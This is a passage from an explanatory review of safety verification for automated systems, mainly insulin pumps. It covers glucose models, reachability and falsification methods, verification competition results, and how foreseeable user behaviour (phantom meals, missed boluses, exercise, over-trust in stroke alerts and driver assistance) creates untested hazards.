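dI/dt = −n × I + u/V

In the first equation, glucose drifts back towards its baseline, insulin removes some of it, and meals add more. In the second, insulin in the blood gradually builds up an effect in the tissues that then fades. In the third, the body clears insulin while the pump supplies it. The values below are population averages for the model from *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026).

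| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Glucose in the blood, in mg/dL | Varies |
| X | Insulin action: the rate at which insulin removes glucose, per minute | Varies |
| I | Insulin in the blood, in thousandths of a unit (mU) per litre | Varies |
| B, J | Baseline glucose and baseline insulin | Depends on the person |
| D | Glucose arriving from a meal, in mg/dL per minute | Varies |
| S | Rate at which glucose returns to baseline without extra insulin | 0.028 per minute |
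| p₂ | Rate at which insulin action fades | 0.025 per minute |
| p₃ | Rate at which insulin in the blood builds up insulin action | 0.000013 per minute² for each mU per litre |
| n | Rate at which the body clears insulin | 0.093 per minute |
| u | Rate at which the pump delivers insulin, in mU per minute | Set by the algorithm |
| V | Volume through which insulin spreads | 12 litres |

The ratio p₃/p₂ measures insulin sensitivity. If insulin stays at a steady level, X settles at (p₃/p₂) × (I − J).

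The model is simple enough to analyse but leaves a lot out. It treats insulin as if the pump delivered it straight into the blood, whereas the simulators that Zhou and colleagues use account for its slow absorption from under the skin. Maity and colleagues simplify the model further by replacing X × G with X times a fixed glucose level, which makes the equations linear but less accurate when glucose is far from baseline.

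### From a range of conditions to a reachable set

Suppose a woman's baseline glucose is 111 mg/dL and her pump has been running about 1.5 units an hour above her usual rate. With average sensitivity, her insulin action would settle at 0.012 per minute. Her sensitivity may be up to a sixth higher or lower, so X is between 0.010 and 0.014. When her glucose is between 100 and 140 mg/dL, she starts a snack containing 20 to 40 grams of carbohydrate, which she absorbs evenly over an hour. If the glucose spreads through 200 decilitres of body fluid, D is between 1.7 and 3.3 mg/dL per minute. She then eats nothing for another hour.

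While X and D are constant, the first equation has an exact solution:

G(t) = E + (G(0) − E) × exp(−(S + X) × t), where E = (S × B + D)/(S + X).

E is the level that glucose approaches. A lower starting level, a smaller snack and a higher sensitivity each reduce glucose at every later moment. The lowest possible curve therefore combines all three, and the highest combines their opposites.

| Time | Lowest glucose (mg/dL) | Highest glucose (mg/dL) |
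|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 140 |
| End of the snack, after 1 hour | 113 | 166 |
| After 2 hours | 77 | 90 |

The reachable set contains every state the system can get into from the given starting conditions. Here, the range of possible glucose levels widens from 40 mg/dL to 54, then narrows to 13 as all the curves fall towards similar levels. Two calculations, covering infinitely many cases, show that glucose stays within 70 to 180 mg/dL, the range in which clinicians want people with diabetes to spend most of their time.

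This shortcut fails once the algorithm reacts to glucose. If the woman starts at 140 instead of 100, the algorithm gives her more insulin. Because insulin acts late, she may end up lower than if she had started at 100. The worst case could be anywhere inside the ranges.

Verification software therefore moves the whole set forward in steps. It works out every dose the algorithm might give for any state in the set, applies the equations for the next five minutes, and encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box. That shape becomes the starting set for the next step.

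### Why no program can answer every question

An insulin system can be described as a hybrid automaton, which has several modes, equations for each mode, and rules for switching between them. A pump that suspends delivery when glucose is low has at least two modes.

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, proved that reachability is undecidable for broad classes of hybrid automata, meaning that no program can determine for every automaton in such a class whether it can reach a given state. Their proof constructs automata that imitate a computer by storing whole numbers of any size in the exact values of continuous variables. Determining whether such an automaton reaches a certain state would mean determining whether a computer program ever stops, which no program can do in every case. The paper also identifies a narrower class for which the question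 is decidable, but its variables must change at rates within fixed limits that do not depend on their current values, a condition that glucose does not meet.

Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is effectively on or off. If engineers know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 300 of these units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

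*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that converts logic puzzles into neural networks. A puzzle with v yes-or-no variables and c conditions becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units. The network can produce a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method that could check every network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

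It may still be possible to verify a particular pump or car despite both results. Undecidability rules out any single method that works for every system in a class, but individual systems may be easy, as the snack example was. Engineers also usually ask about a limited period, and a human body does not store numbers with unlimited precision. NP-completeness concerns how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with their size, so a particular network may take seconds to check. However, a particular system may also be hard to verify.

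Ngabonziza and colleagues write that the general verification problem cannot be solved accurately in limited time. For some classes of hybrid automata, even unlimited time would not be enough. But the general result is not evidence that any specific insulin system is too hard to verify.

### Safe, unsafe or undetermined

When software cannot compute the exact reachable set, it can use over-approximation, which means computing a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set stays within the safe range, so does the exact one, and the software has proved the system safe. If the software finds an actual run that leaves the safe range, the system is unsafe. If the larger set leaves the safe range but the software finds no such run, it cannot determine whether the system is safe.

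Suppose the same woman has eaten nothing and her insulin action is exactly 0.012, but engineers know only that S is between 0.024 and 0.031. Her glucose settles at S × B/(S + X), which is lowest when S is 0.024:

0.024 × 111/(0.024 + 0.012) = 74 mg/dL.

If she starts above that level, she stays above the safety limit of 70. However, Ngabonziza and colleagues write the glucose equation in a form that is mathematically equivalent but contains S twice, as −(S + X) × G + S × B + D. Simple software treats the two occurrences as independent. For its lower bound, it combines the smallest S in one place with the largest in the other:

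0.024 × 111/(0.031 + 0.012) = 62 mg/dL.

A person cannot have two values of S at the same moment, but the software has not ruled this out. Its lower bound of 62 is below the safety limit of 70, so it cannot prove the system safe. The true minimum is 74, so there is no failing run for it to find either, and the case remains undetermined.

Splitting the range can resolve this. If the software divides the values of S at 0.0275, the lower bounds for the two halves are 67 and 71, so only the first half is still undetermined. Splitting that half again gives bounds of 71 and 72, which completes the proof. Here three pieces are enough, but splitting each of ten uncertain quantities into three would produce 59,049 pieces.

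Errors also build up over time, because each step starts from the enlarged box that the previous step produced. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools for systems with neural controllers often had large errors of this kind.

Undetermined cases count as corner cases. In this example, however, the woman was safe throughout, and better software removed the corner case without any change to her pump. The number of undetermined cases depends on the software and the time allowed, so it is not a count of dangers.

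### Searching for a failing run

Falsification is a search for a simulated run that breaks a safety rule. The software picks a starting state and a sequence of meals, simulates the result, and adjusts its choices to bring the next run closer to failure. One failing run shows that the system can break the rule in simulation. If the search finds none, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed a failing run.

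The software needs a precise rule and a way to measure how close each run came to breaking it. Signal temporal logic provides both. It combines comparisons, such as "glucose is at least 70", with "not", "and", and time operators: "globally" (at every moment in an interval), "eventually" (at some moment) and "until". Maity and colleagues require that glucose is globally above 70 mg/dL.

A robustness score measures the margin by which a run satisfies the rule. For a single reading, it is the value minus the threshold. For a "globally" rule, the score is the lowest margin at any moment, and for an "eventually" rule it is the highest. Under Maity and colleagues' rule, a day with a minimum glucose of 95 scores 25, one with a minimum of 74 scores 4, and one with a minimum of 66 scores −4. If changing the meals or doses lowers the score from 25 to 4, a falsifier can keep changing them in the same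 direction.

The score depends on what the engineers chose to measure. Five minutes at 66 mg/dL scores worse than six hours at 67, although the six hours would probably do more harm. The rule can also miss a fault. The 670G's cartridge error broke the 70 mg/dL rule only in combination with phantom meals, so a search without them would have missed it.

### What current tools can handle

The annual VNN-COMP contest tests verification software on neural networks separately from the machines they control. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven took part in 2026. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for an undetermined result. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, since verification software can have bugs.

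One long-standing benchmark consists of 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Checking a single property originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each check. The contest also includes a much larger network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The questions about it range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the tools may not be able to answer all of them.

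Verification software can fail to reach an answer even on networks that researchers train to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers. The tool that went on to win the 2026 contest had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them, and it ran out of time on 2,994, about 5%. Those 2,994 questions used nearly 35 days of computing time. For one network, 14% of the questions timed out.

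The questions are also narrow. Another of the six classified 84% of images correctly, and the tool proved that 66% of images would still be classified correctly if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. In another benchmark, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof would not cover fog or an unfamiliar vehicle, because they change the image far more.

A proof may not apply exactly to the program that runs on the device, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Near a safety limit, a counterexample that holds in one program may fail in another. The 2026 organisers therefore checked counterexamples on one fixed version of the software.

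*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers neural controllers connected to a model of a physical system, which is closer to what verifying a pump or car requires. Four tools attempted 12 tasks. The controllers had at most about 1,000 units, far fewer than the largest networks that researchers analyse without such a model.

| Task | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
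|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 50 | Safe, 3 seconds | Safe, 3 seconds | Safe, 0.5 seconds |
| Hold a small drone at a set height | 50 | Safe, 33 seconds | Safe, 58 minutes | Undetermined |
| Balance a double pendulum (less robust controller) | 20 | Undetermined | Safe, 67 seconds | Safe, 14 minutes |
| Limit a spacecraft's speed while docking | 40 | Undetermined | No result | Undetermined |

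The fourth tool, immrax, also verified the car task. It took 0.12 seconds, but it modelled the controller as adjusting continuously instead of ten times a second. The table has no immrax results for the other three tasks.

Whether a verdict is undetermined depends heavily on the tool's method. CORA could not determine whether the pendulum case was safe, but CROWN-Reach proved it safe by splitting the range of starting conditions into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach did so with 72. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces to verify the drone, which JuliaReach could verify only when the range of starting conditions was 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

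Falsification, which means finding a run that fails, was often quicker than verification. A second pendulum controller, described as more robust, had to stay within tighter limits, and three tools found a failing run in less than six seconds. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both started from the highest value of every variable.

The car task is only a limited model of driving. Two cars travel in a single lane, 79 to 100 metres apart, and the front one slows down. The network has 100 hidden units and receives distance and speed as exact numbers, so the proof does not cover cameras or other sensors. Such a proof could not have revealed the failure in Tempe, where Uber's software misjudged what the object ahead was and where it was heading.

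Sasaki and colleagues found almost the same set of safe, unsafe and undetermined results as in 2025, although some calculations were faster. JuliaReach's time on the pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. None of the tasks involved insulin. An algorithm that doses insulin every five minutes takes 288 steps a day, more than any task in the table, and the computed set tends to grow over long sequences of steps.

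### Proofs that cover a lifetime

Some proofs avoid these steps. In the minimal model, when glucose is exactly 70 and no food is being absorbed, its rate of change is S × (B − 70) − 70 × X. For the woman in the snack example, S is 0.028 and B is 111, so the rate is positive whenever X is below 0.0164. As long as X stays below that value, glucose that starts above 70 cannot fall below it, however much time passes, because it would already be rising when it reached 70.

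A proof of this kind remains valid as long as the model and its assumptions do, which means that long use alone is not a computational obstacle.

Singh and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this argument for an insulin algorithm that needs no meal announcements. They prove that glucose and the pump's delivery rate always stay within chosen limits if six conditions hold. One condition applies the argument above to the insulin action that remains after the algorithm has stopped the pump. Others require that the pump can deliver enough insulin for the largest meal and that the body clears insulin fast enough, since the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered.

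The proof assumes that the person's insulin sensitivity and other characteristics stay within known ranges, and that D is between zero and a known maximum. Hard exercise after dinner could violate both assumptions. It could raise insulin sensitivity above the assumed range. Working muscles also take up glucose without insulin, which acts like a negative D.

The algorithm also has to estimate X and I, because a glucose sensor measures neither. Singh and colleagues treat three standard deviations as a firm limit on the estimation error. If the errors follow a bell curve, each estimate would exceed its limit about 0.27% of the time, or four minutes a day. That may rarely matter, but it makes the guarantee weaker than the theorem implies. They also tested the algorithm in simulation on a more detailed model with 13 variables, which the theorem does not cover.

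Similar proofs are possible for neural networks. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on synthetic data to choose antibiotic doses, and verifies a property of the network which implies that automated dosing never takes the drug above its upper safe limit, however long treatment lasts. The proof is probably easier than it would be for insulin, because antibiotic dosing has no equivalent of an unannounced meal.

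### Choosing cases from a user's habits

When engineers cannot get a proof, they have to choose which cases to simulate. If a user can do one of five things each half hour (eat, take insulin, walk, exercise hard or rest), one day has 5⁴⁸ possible sequences, a number with 34 digits. Ngabonziza and colleagues propose narrowing these down with a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each action based on the current one. The system would learn the probabilities from the user's data, and engineers would simulate the likely sequences.

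Suppose the woman rests after 90% of her dinners, walks after 9% and exercises hard after 1%. Testers using the chain would focus on the evenings she has most often, which is useful if a common sequence turns out to be mildly harmful. But if they simulate the cases in order of probability until they have covered 99% of her evenings, they will not test hard exercise, which is the dangerous case. She would exercise hard after dinner three or four times a year, or about 146 times in 40 years.

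The chain also estimates probabilities only for actions in its data. If she had never exercised hard after any of 365 dinners, a chain based on simple counts would put the probability at zero. By the rule of three, she could still do so up to about three times a year.

A simple Markov chain also bases the probability of each action only on the action before it. If she eats dinner, rests for half an hour and then runs, the probability of the run depends only on the rest, even though the insulin from dinner is still active. Engineers can include earlier actions in each state, but including the last three gives 125 combinations instead of five, many of which would appear rarely or never in her data.

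A better method would assess danger and frequency separately. Engineers could use falsification to find sequences with low robustness scores, then use the chain to estimate how often she would follow them. A rare sequence would stay on the list if it was dangerous enough.

Ngabonziza and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They suggest adding rules from experts, marking each as rare or common according to the user's data, and favouring the rare ones when searching for critical cases. They report no test of this in the 2026 paper, though they cite their own earlier work on the Markov chain. Expert rules would help with known hazards such as exercise after dinner, but nobody could have written one for the 670G's cartridge error before it first occurred.

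## Use that designers did not foresee

The last cause Ngabonziza and colleagues name is use that arises from how people interact with a system. They propose modeling it with a Markov chain, but Maity and colleagues, from the same laboratory, doubt that a random process can describe people who respond to what they see. For example, a woman with an insulin pump takes extra insulin because her glucose is high, and the extra insulin then changes her glucose, the algorithm's next doses and her own next decision.

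### Why users are not random noise

Many control methods treat human inputs as outside disturbances that follow a known distribution, like gusts of wind. Suppose a fault delays a woman's insulin on one day in 20, and she takes an extra correction dose on one day in 20. A delay raises her glucose, and she takes corrections when her glucose is high. If she responds to every delay, the two events coincide on one day in 20. A model that had the right frequency for each event but treated them as independent would predict the dangerous combination only about once in 400 days, an underestimate by a factor of 20.

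Engineers can build a patient's response into a probabilistic model by making the probability of a correction depend on the glucose reading, its trend and any alarm. Maity and colleagues' objection therefore applies only to probabilistic models that leave out the causes of an action. Getting the right data is harder, because a patient's records contain no response to a fault that has never occurred, and her responses change as she learns. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients* describes trained patients who often entered the wrong amount of carbohydrate and so got poor advice from their dose calculators. After several such experiences they trusted the calculators less and used them less, so a model based on their first month would have mispredicted their behavior in the second year.

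Harm can also occur when the user and the algorithm each respond sensibly. Renard, Joubert and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Efficacy of Sustained Automated Insulin Delivery*, studied 72 adults at high risk of low glucose. Automation reduced low glucose overall, but Springer Medicine reports two severe episodes among people using it and none among those using an ordinary pump. In both cases, the person swallowed glucose to treat a low, and the system responded to the rise with an automatic correction dose that lowered glucose again. Testing the algorithm on a simulated patient who takes no action would not reveal this problem.

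### Exercise after dinner

These effects can be large. Suppose that for the woman who exercises after dinner, one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL. The calculator's recommended dose for a 60-gram meal is 6 units. If hard exercise raises her insulin sensitivity by half, those 6 units act like 9, and her glucose ends up about 120 mg/dL (3 × 40) below the planned level.

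If the plan was to finish at 120 mg/dL, the arithmetic puts her final glucose level at zero. In reality, her liver would release glucose, the algorithm would cut back her insulin, and she would probably feel ill and eat something. Together, these defences have to make up the 120 mg/dL difference.

The right dose would have been 4 units, which would have acted like 6. Once she has taken 6 units, she needs another 30 grams of carbohydrate to match them. The algorithm can only withhold background insulin. At a background rate of 1 unit an hour, it would have to stop delivery for at least two hours to offset the excess, while the meal dose was already acting under her skin.

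In interviews about a dose-calculator app, *Qualitative assessment of user experiences of a novel smart phone application* found four participants who overrode the advised dose for reasons such as being active or having a snack. Another rarely checked the advice and preferred to be told what to take. Testers who give every simulated patient the calculator's dose leave out the people who override it.

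A lasting change in activity causes more trouble than a single run. *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* reports interviews with people who had become more active, but whose systems kept dosing insulin as if they were still inactive. Some had several episodes of low glucose a day, particularly in the first few days, and nobody had taught them what to do. When they asked for help, they were told to turn the automation off until the pump had adapted. They then had to manage their insulin by hand just when their needs had changed, and after they had grown used to the automation.

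*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Nefs, 2022) describes other users who limit exercise or carbohydrate because the system controls their glucose better when there are fewer disturbances. Their records look excellent but contain little evidence about how the system handles exercise.

### Missed and misjudged meals

Estimating carbohydrate is hard even for people who do it every day. *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals* found that people with type 1 diabetes misjudged it by an average of 27.9 grams. At 10 grams per unit, that is a dosing error of 2.8 units, enough to change blood glucose by about 112 mg/dL, nearly as much as in the exercise example. Overestimates are the bigger problem because the system cannot make up for the excess dose, as *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*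 warns.

Users also forget to announce meals. Coutant, Bismuth and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses*, followed 60 children aged 6 to 12 and identified missed doses by looking for sharp glucose rises at mealtimes without a dose. The children missed at least one meal dose on 12% of days before automation and on 22% of days after 72 weeks with it. Individual rates ranged from 1% to 84% of days.

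The table gives the share of time that the children's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Meal doses missed that day | Sensor and pump without automation | Automation day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 67% |
| One | 49.5% | 64.5% |
| Two or more | 45% | 62% |

Automation made a missed dose less harmful. A day with two missed doses under automation was better than a day with no missed doses and no automation, so the increase in missed doses did not cancel the benefit. Automation may have encouraged the forgetting by giving families less reason to remember. But the children also grew more than a year older during the study, and older children may forget more anyway.

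The trial began with a two-week introductory period when the children missed almost no doses. Coutant and colleagues considered this too good to be typical, so they took their baseline from a later period, when a software error had forced the children to stop using the automation. Researchers running a short trial could easily have mistaken those first two weeks for normal behaviour.

In *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*, Royston, Ware and colleagues (2026) followed 48 young people for four years from diagnosis. Their meal doses fell from 5.5 to 3.7 a day, and the carbohydrate they entered fell from 236 to 184 grams a day, although growing teenagers probably eat more each year. The insulin-dosing algorithm made up part of the difference, and the share of insulin that came from meal doses fell from 58% to 34%. Time in the target glucose range fell from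 81% to 65%.

Unannounced and underestimated meals probably explain only some of that decline. People who have just developed type 1 diabetes still make a little insulin but gradually lose that ability, and puberty makes the body respond less to insulin. Royston and colleagues also had no food diaries, so they could not tell unannounced meals from skipped ones. Whatever the causes, a three-month trial would have ended with the figure at 81%.

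Some people stop using the automation. *Closed-loop systems*, a review, reports that 33% of adults had given up automation on Medtronic's 670G insulin pump within a year and 30% of children within six months, mainly because of sensor problems, alarms and the work involved. The company's next model fixed many of these problems.

### Meals that nobody ate

Users of automated insulin systems enter phantom meals, which they don't eat, to get more insulin than the algorithm would otherwise give. Algorithms limit doses for safety, and *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that these limits can leave glucose too high during illness, before a period or after a fatty meal. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a woman using an open-source system says she adds a few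 "fake carbs" to make it react more aggressively.

There is no good count of how often people do this. Nefs suspects it is more common than clinicians realise, because many users hesitate to admit it.

Some pregnant women are now advised to enter false information into their automated insulin delivery systems. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* reports that researchers in a trial of Medtronic's 780G recommended entering more carbohydrate than the women ate. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a statement by Italian diabetes societies, suggests adding 10–70% to the carbohydrate entered when using Medtronic's SmartGuard software. SmartGuard reduces a meal's insulin dose when it predicts low glucose, and users cannot switch this feature off. The same statement advises users of Tandem's Control-IQ not to rely on entering carbohydrate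 they haven't eaten, especially in its sleep mode.

A woman who changed pumps could easily keep the habit. If she entered 90 grams for a 60-gram meal and the new pump did not reduce the dose, she would get 9 units instead of 6, the same excess as in the exercise example.

False entries also corrupt the data. Ngabonziza and colleagues want to learn each person's habits from her device, but the device stores a made-up meal as an ordinary one. They do consider users who falsify sensor data, but as a security problem, in which a patient tries to mislead whoever analyses the results. The woman who enters carbohydrates she hasn't eaten is trying to get better treatment and has found no other way to get it.

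### The loose cartridge

The 670G cartridge fault starts with a break in the plastic retainer ring that locks the insulin cartridge in place. The break can open a gap between the cartridge and the part that pushes on it, and the pump then delivers too little insulin. According to Maity and colleagues, the pump's log still looks normal.

Suppose the woman takes 6 units for her 60-gram dinner, and the fault holds back 80% of them. After an hour and a half, her glucose is 120 mg/dL above where it should be. An ordinary correction calculator subtracts insulin that is still active, and it counts all 6 units as delivered, so it advises little or no extra insulin. She instead enters a phantom meal of 30 grams and gets 3 more units. If the held-back insulin is then released, she has received 9 units for a meal that needed 6, and her glucose again ends up about 120 mg/dL too low.

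The excess equals the dose she added. If she had done nothing, her glucose would have stayed high for longer but ended roughly where she planned. This is why the fault alone never took glucose below the 70 mg/dL limit in Maity and colleagues' simulations. Doing nothing would still have been a bad rule, because she would have needed the correction if the insulin had never arrived.

FDA notices describe a different way an overdose can happen. The notice for the expanded recall, FDA's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing*, explains that a user with a broken ring may push the loose cartridge back in while the tube is still attached to her body, which can force a large dose into her at once. The notice does not mention delayed insulin arriving on top of corrections. Maity and colleagues have shown that their sequence can occur in simulation, but it is not the documented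 cause of the injuries.

Maity and colleagues also overstate the injuries about ninefold. Citing the FDA, they attribute 1 death and 20,000 injuries to the system, but the agency's original notice, *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing* (2020), lists 26,421 complaints, 2,175 injuries and 1 death. They may have confused complaints with injuries. Even the lower figure is uncertain, since the FDA cautioned in its later notice that the reported harm may not have been directly related to the damaged rings.

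According to FDA's warning letter *Medtronic, Inc. MARCS-CMS 617539* (2021), Medtronic began investigating broken rings in June 2016. The company rated the risk of serious harm as "improbable". It planned to tell customers that year, then decided against it. By the time it began the recall in November 2019, it had received more than 74,000 complaints about the rings.

The FDA objected to how Medtronic had calculated the risk. Its revised formula in 2021 used all the pumps it had shipped as the denominator, including some that no patient was using, which made harm look rarer than it was. Medtronic had also changed the ring. Between December 2019 and May 2021, it received 887 complaints about the new ring, and for 772 of them it cited its investigation of the old ring instead of opening a new investigation.

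According to the 2020 notice, Medtronic started distributing the 670G in June 2017, a year after that investigation began. The later notice gives May 2015. If 2017 is right, Medtronic already knew of the ring fault from related pumps, so the fault was never an unknown unknown on the 670G. In Maity and colleagues' lattice, it would be an error that was known in the field but that this system had no safeguard against.

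### When no alert means no stroke

Doctors can also create an untested situation by using software for a purpose its makers did not test. The FDA cleared several stroke programs to prioritise scans, so that a specialist looks sooner at those with a suspected blockage. A specialist should still read the rest, and it is dangerous for a doctor to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is blocked.

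In April 2022, the FDA wrote to remind health care providers of this limit. It stressed that the software does not replace a specialist's reading of the images and may not assess every vessel where a blockage can occur.

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people with suspected strokes, and 80 have a blocked large vessel. A program that misses one blockage in eight, about the rate in Viz.ai's original study, flags 70 of the 80. If it also flags a tenth of the other 920 patients, it raises 92 false alarms and leaves 838 patients without an alert, only 10 of whom have a blockage.

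A doctor who assumed there was no blockage whenever the program raised no alert would be right almost 99% of the time, so she would learn to trust it. But the 10 patients she was wrong about are an eighth of everyone who needed urgent treatment. If the hospital uses the program only to decide which scans to read first, those 10 wait longer, but a specialist should still find the blockage. If doctors rely on it to rule out a blockage, the same errors may leave those patients untreated.

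Human review does not automatically prevent this. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can catch only the errors they can detect, and a missed blockage produces no alert to question. They also warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A junior doctor at night, with no specialist available to read the scan, would be in that position. To estimate the harm, hospitals would have to record how often doctors act on the absence of an alert, which is much harder than recording alerts.

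### Drivers who stop watching

In 2020, IIHS and MIT researchers reported on 20 volunteers who drove cars with driver-assistance features for a month. Those whose car could keep itself in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The study was small, but it followed the same people throughout. The change resembles the one Coutant and colleagues saw in children after a careful first two weeks.

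Crash investigations also show what inattention can lead to. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In more than half of the frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash. Crash files can't show how often supervision fails because they omit the occasions when a driver stepped in successfully.

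People can also pay less attention because the software has improved. Suppose a car needs help once per 1,000 miles and its driver responds in time in 99% of cases, so one failure goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it needs help only once per 10,000 miles, but the driver pays less attention and responds in time in only 90% of cases. One failure still goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles, even though a test of the software alone would show a tenfold improvement.

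*Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) calls the underlying mistake a "latent functionality gap", in which designers overestimate what the software can do and a person unexpectedly has to fill in without the time or information to do it. The paper notes that Uber's test vehicle did not warn its operator when the software had trouble identifying an object, or check whether she was watching.

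### Who made the error?

Manufacturers have some reason to call these cases user error. The woman could have entered the run into her pump, the driver agreed to watch the road, and the stroke software's maker stated its intended use in the instructions. No maker can guard against everything a determined user might do, and teaching can prevent some mistakes. Royston and colleagues recommend more education about counting carbohydrate and dosing for meals.

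Safety standards require designers to consider uses that depart from the instructions. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. SOTIF has a similar requirement for cars. By this definition, most of the uses in this section were foreseeable. For example, people drop insulin pumps, and Medtronic's *Update to Recall of MiniMed™ 600 Series Insulin Pumps* (2021) describes the new ring as better able to withstand an accidental drop or bump. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall MiniMed 670G System with SmartGuard* (2020) lists the cause as "Device Design".

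Makers have tested for some of these mistakes. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* describes a study in which adults deliberately skipped a meal dose or took one 30% too large, because the researchers expected both mistakes to be common. After the oversized dose, blood glucose stayed above 70 mg/dL in 10 of 12 people. With so few people, the true share who would fall below that level could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The study lasted 54 hours in a supervised hotel and excluded strenuous exercise, the thing most likely to make an oversized dose dangerous.

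"Unforeseen" best describes combinations like this. Designers knew about exercise, oversized doses and delayed insulin separately, but they could not test every way these might coincide. They can at least look for combinations in which one event prompts the next. In the Renard episodes, people took sugar to treat low glucose, and the sugar triggered more insulin. This sequence had only two steps, and an engineer who asked what people do when their glucose is low could have predicted it.

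Safeguards can also cause misuse. Medtronic's software reduces meal doses to prevent low glucose, so doctors have advised patients to report larger meals than they eat. An official way to request more insulin, such as the function that the Cambridge researchers studied, lets the algorithm distinguish such a request from a meal.

### Removing the meal announcement

The most direct remedy is a fully closed-loop system, which needs no meal announcements, so users cannot forget or falsify them. People who miss the most doses would probably benefit most.

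*Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* explains that, with early versions of the artificial pancreas, glucose consistently rose too high after eating and later fell too low when there was no meal dose or announcement. The algorithm could respond only after the food had begun to raise glucose, and the insulin it gave was still acting after the body had absorbed the food.

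More recent results are better. In a 2023 trial by Boughton and colleagues at Cambridge, 26 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes kept their glucose in the target range 50% of the time with a fully closed loop, against 36% with an ordinary pump and sensor. That is a large gain, but someone who already reaches 70% by announcing every meal might do worse after switching. In a hospital study published as an ATTD conference abstract in 2022, patients on a fully automated system had low glucose only 0.1% of the time and no severe episodes. This is weak evidence about life at home, because hospital patients have staff nearby and are less active. Newer algorithms may do better than those in either study.

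Removing meal announcements also creates new corner cases. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* tested two open-source algorithms on three kinds of meal. Both gave too much insulin after a breakfast of fast-absorbing carbohydrate, the only meal after which the pigs needed rescue sugar. A rapid rise in glucose looks like the start of a large meal, and by the time glucose levels off, the algorithm has already delivered the insulin. This could also worsen the problem in the Renard trial, because an algorithm that infers meals from rising glucose may mistake sugar taken to treat low glucose for a meal.

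Users can also lose the habit of announcing meals. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* found that most participants struggled to go back to counting carbohydrates after a trial ended. Almost all recovered the skill within a few days, but one still sometimes forgot meal doses several months later. Someone who had used a fully closed loop for ten years might struggle much more if her pump broke.

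Even partial automation may carry a risk of this kind. HealthDay's *Study Explores Effect of Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy on Diabetic Complications* (2025) reports that young people whose systems still required them to announce meals had a higher risk of ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, than those without automation. Their risk of coma from low glucose was lower, and their overall rate of severe low glucose was about the same. One possible explanation for the ketoacidosis is that people who trust the automation are slower to notice when insulin has stopped reaching them, but this association cannot establish the cause.

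A fully closed-loop insulin system doesn't need the user's input at mealtimes, but her other activities still affect how her body responds to insulin. If she runs after dinner, her body will respond more strongly to whatever insulin the algorithm has just given. Unless she enters the run, the system will detect the change only when her glucose starts to fall.

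## Bodies, roads and software that change

Waymo's 271 million miles, a 13-week insulin trial and a study of 300 stored scans each predict later use only as far as later use resembles the test. Let f be the share of exposure that a system spends in one kind of situation and h the rate of harm in that situation. The overall hazard rate is the sum over all the kinds:

λ = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + f₃h₃ + …

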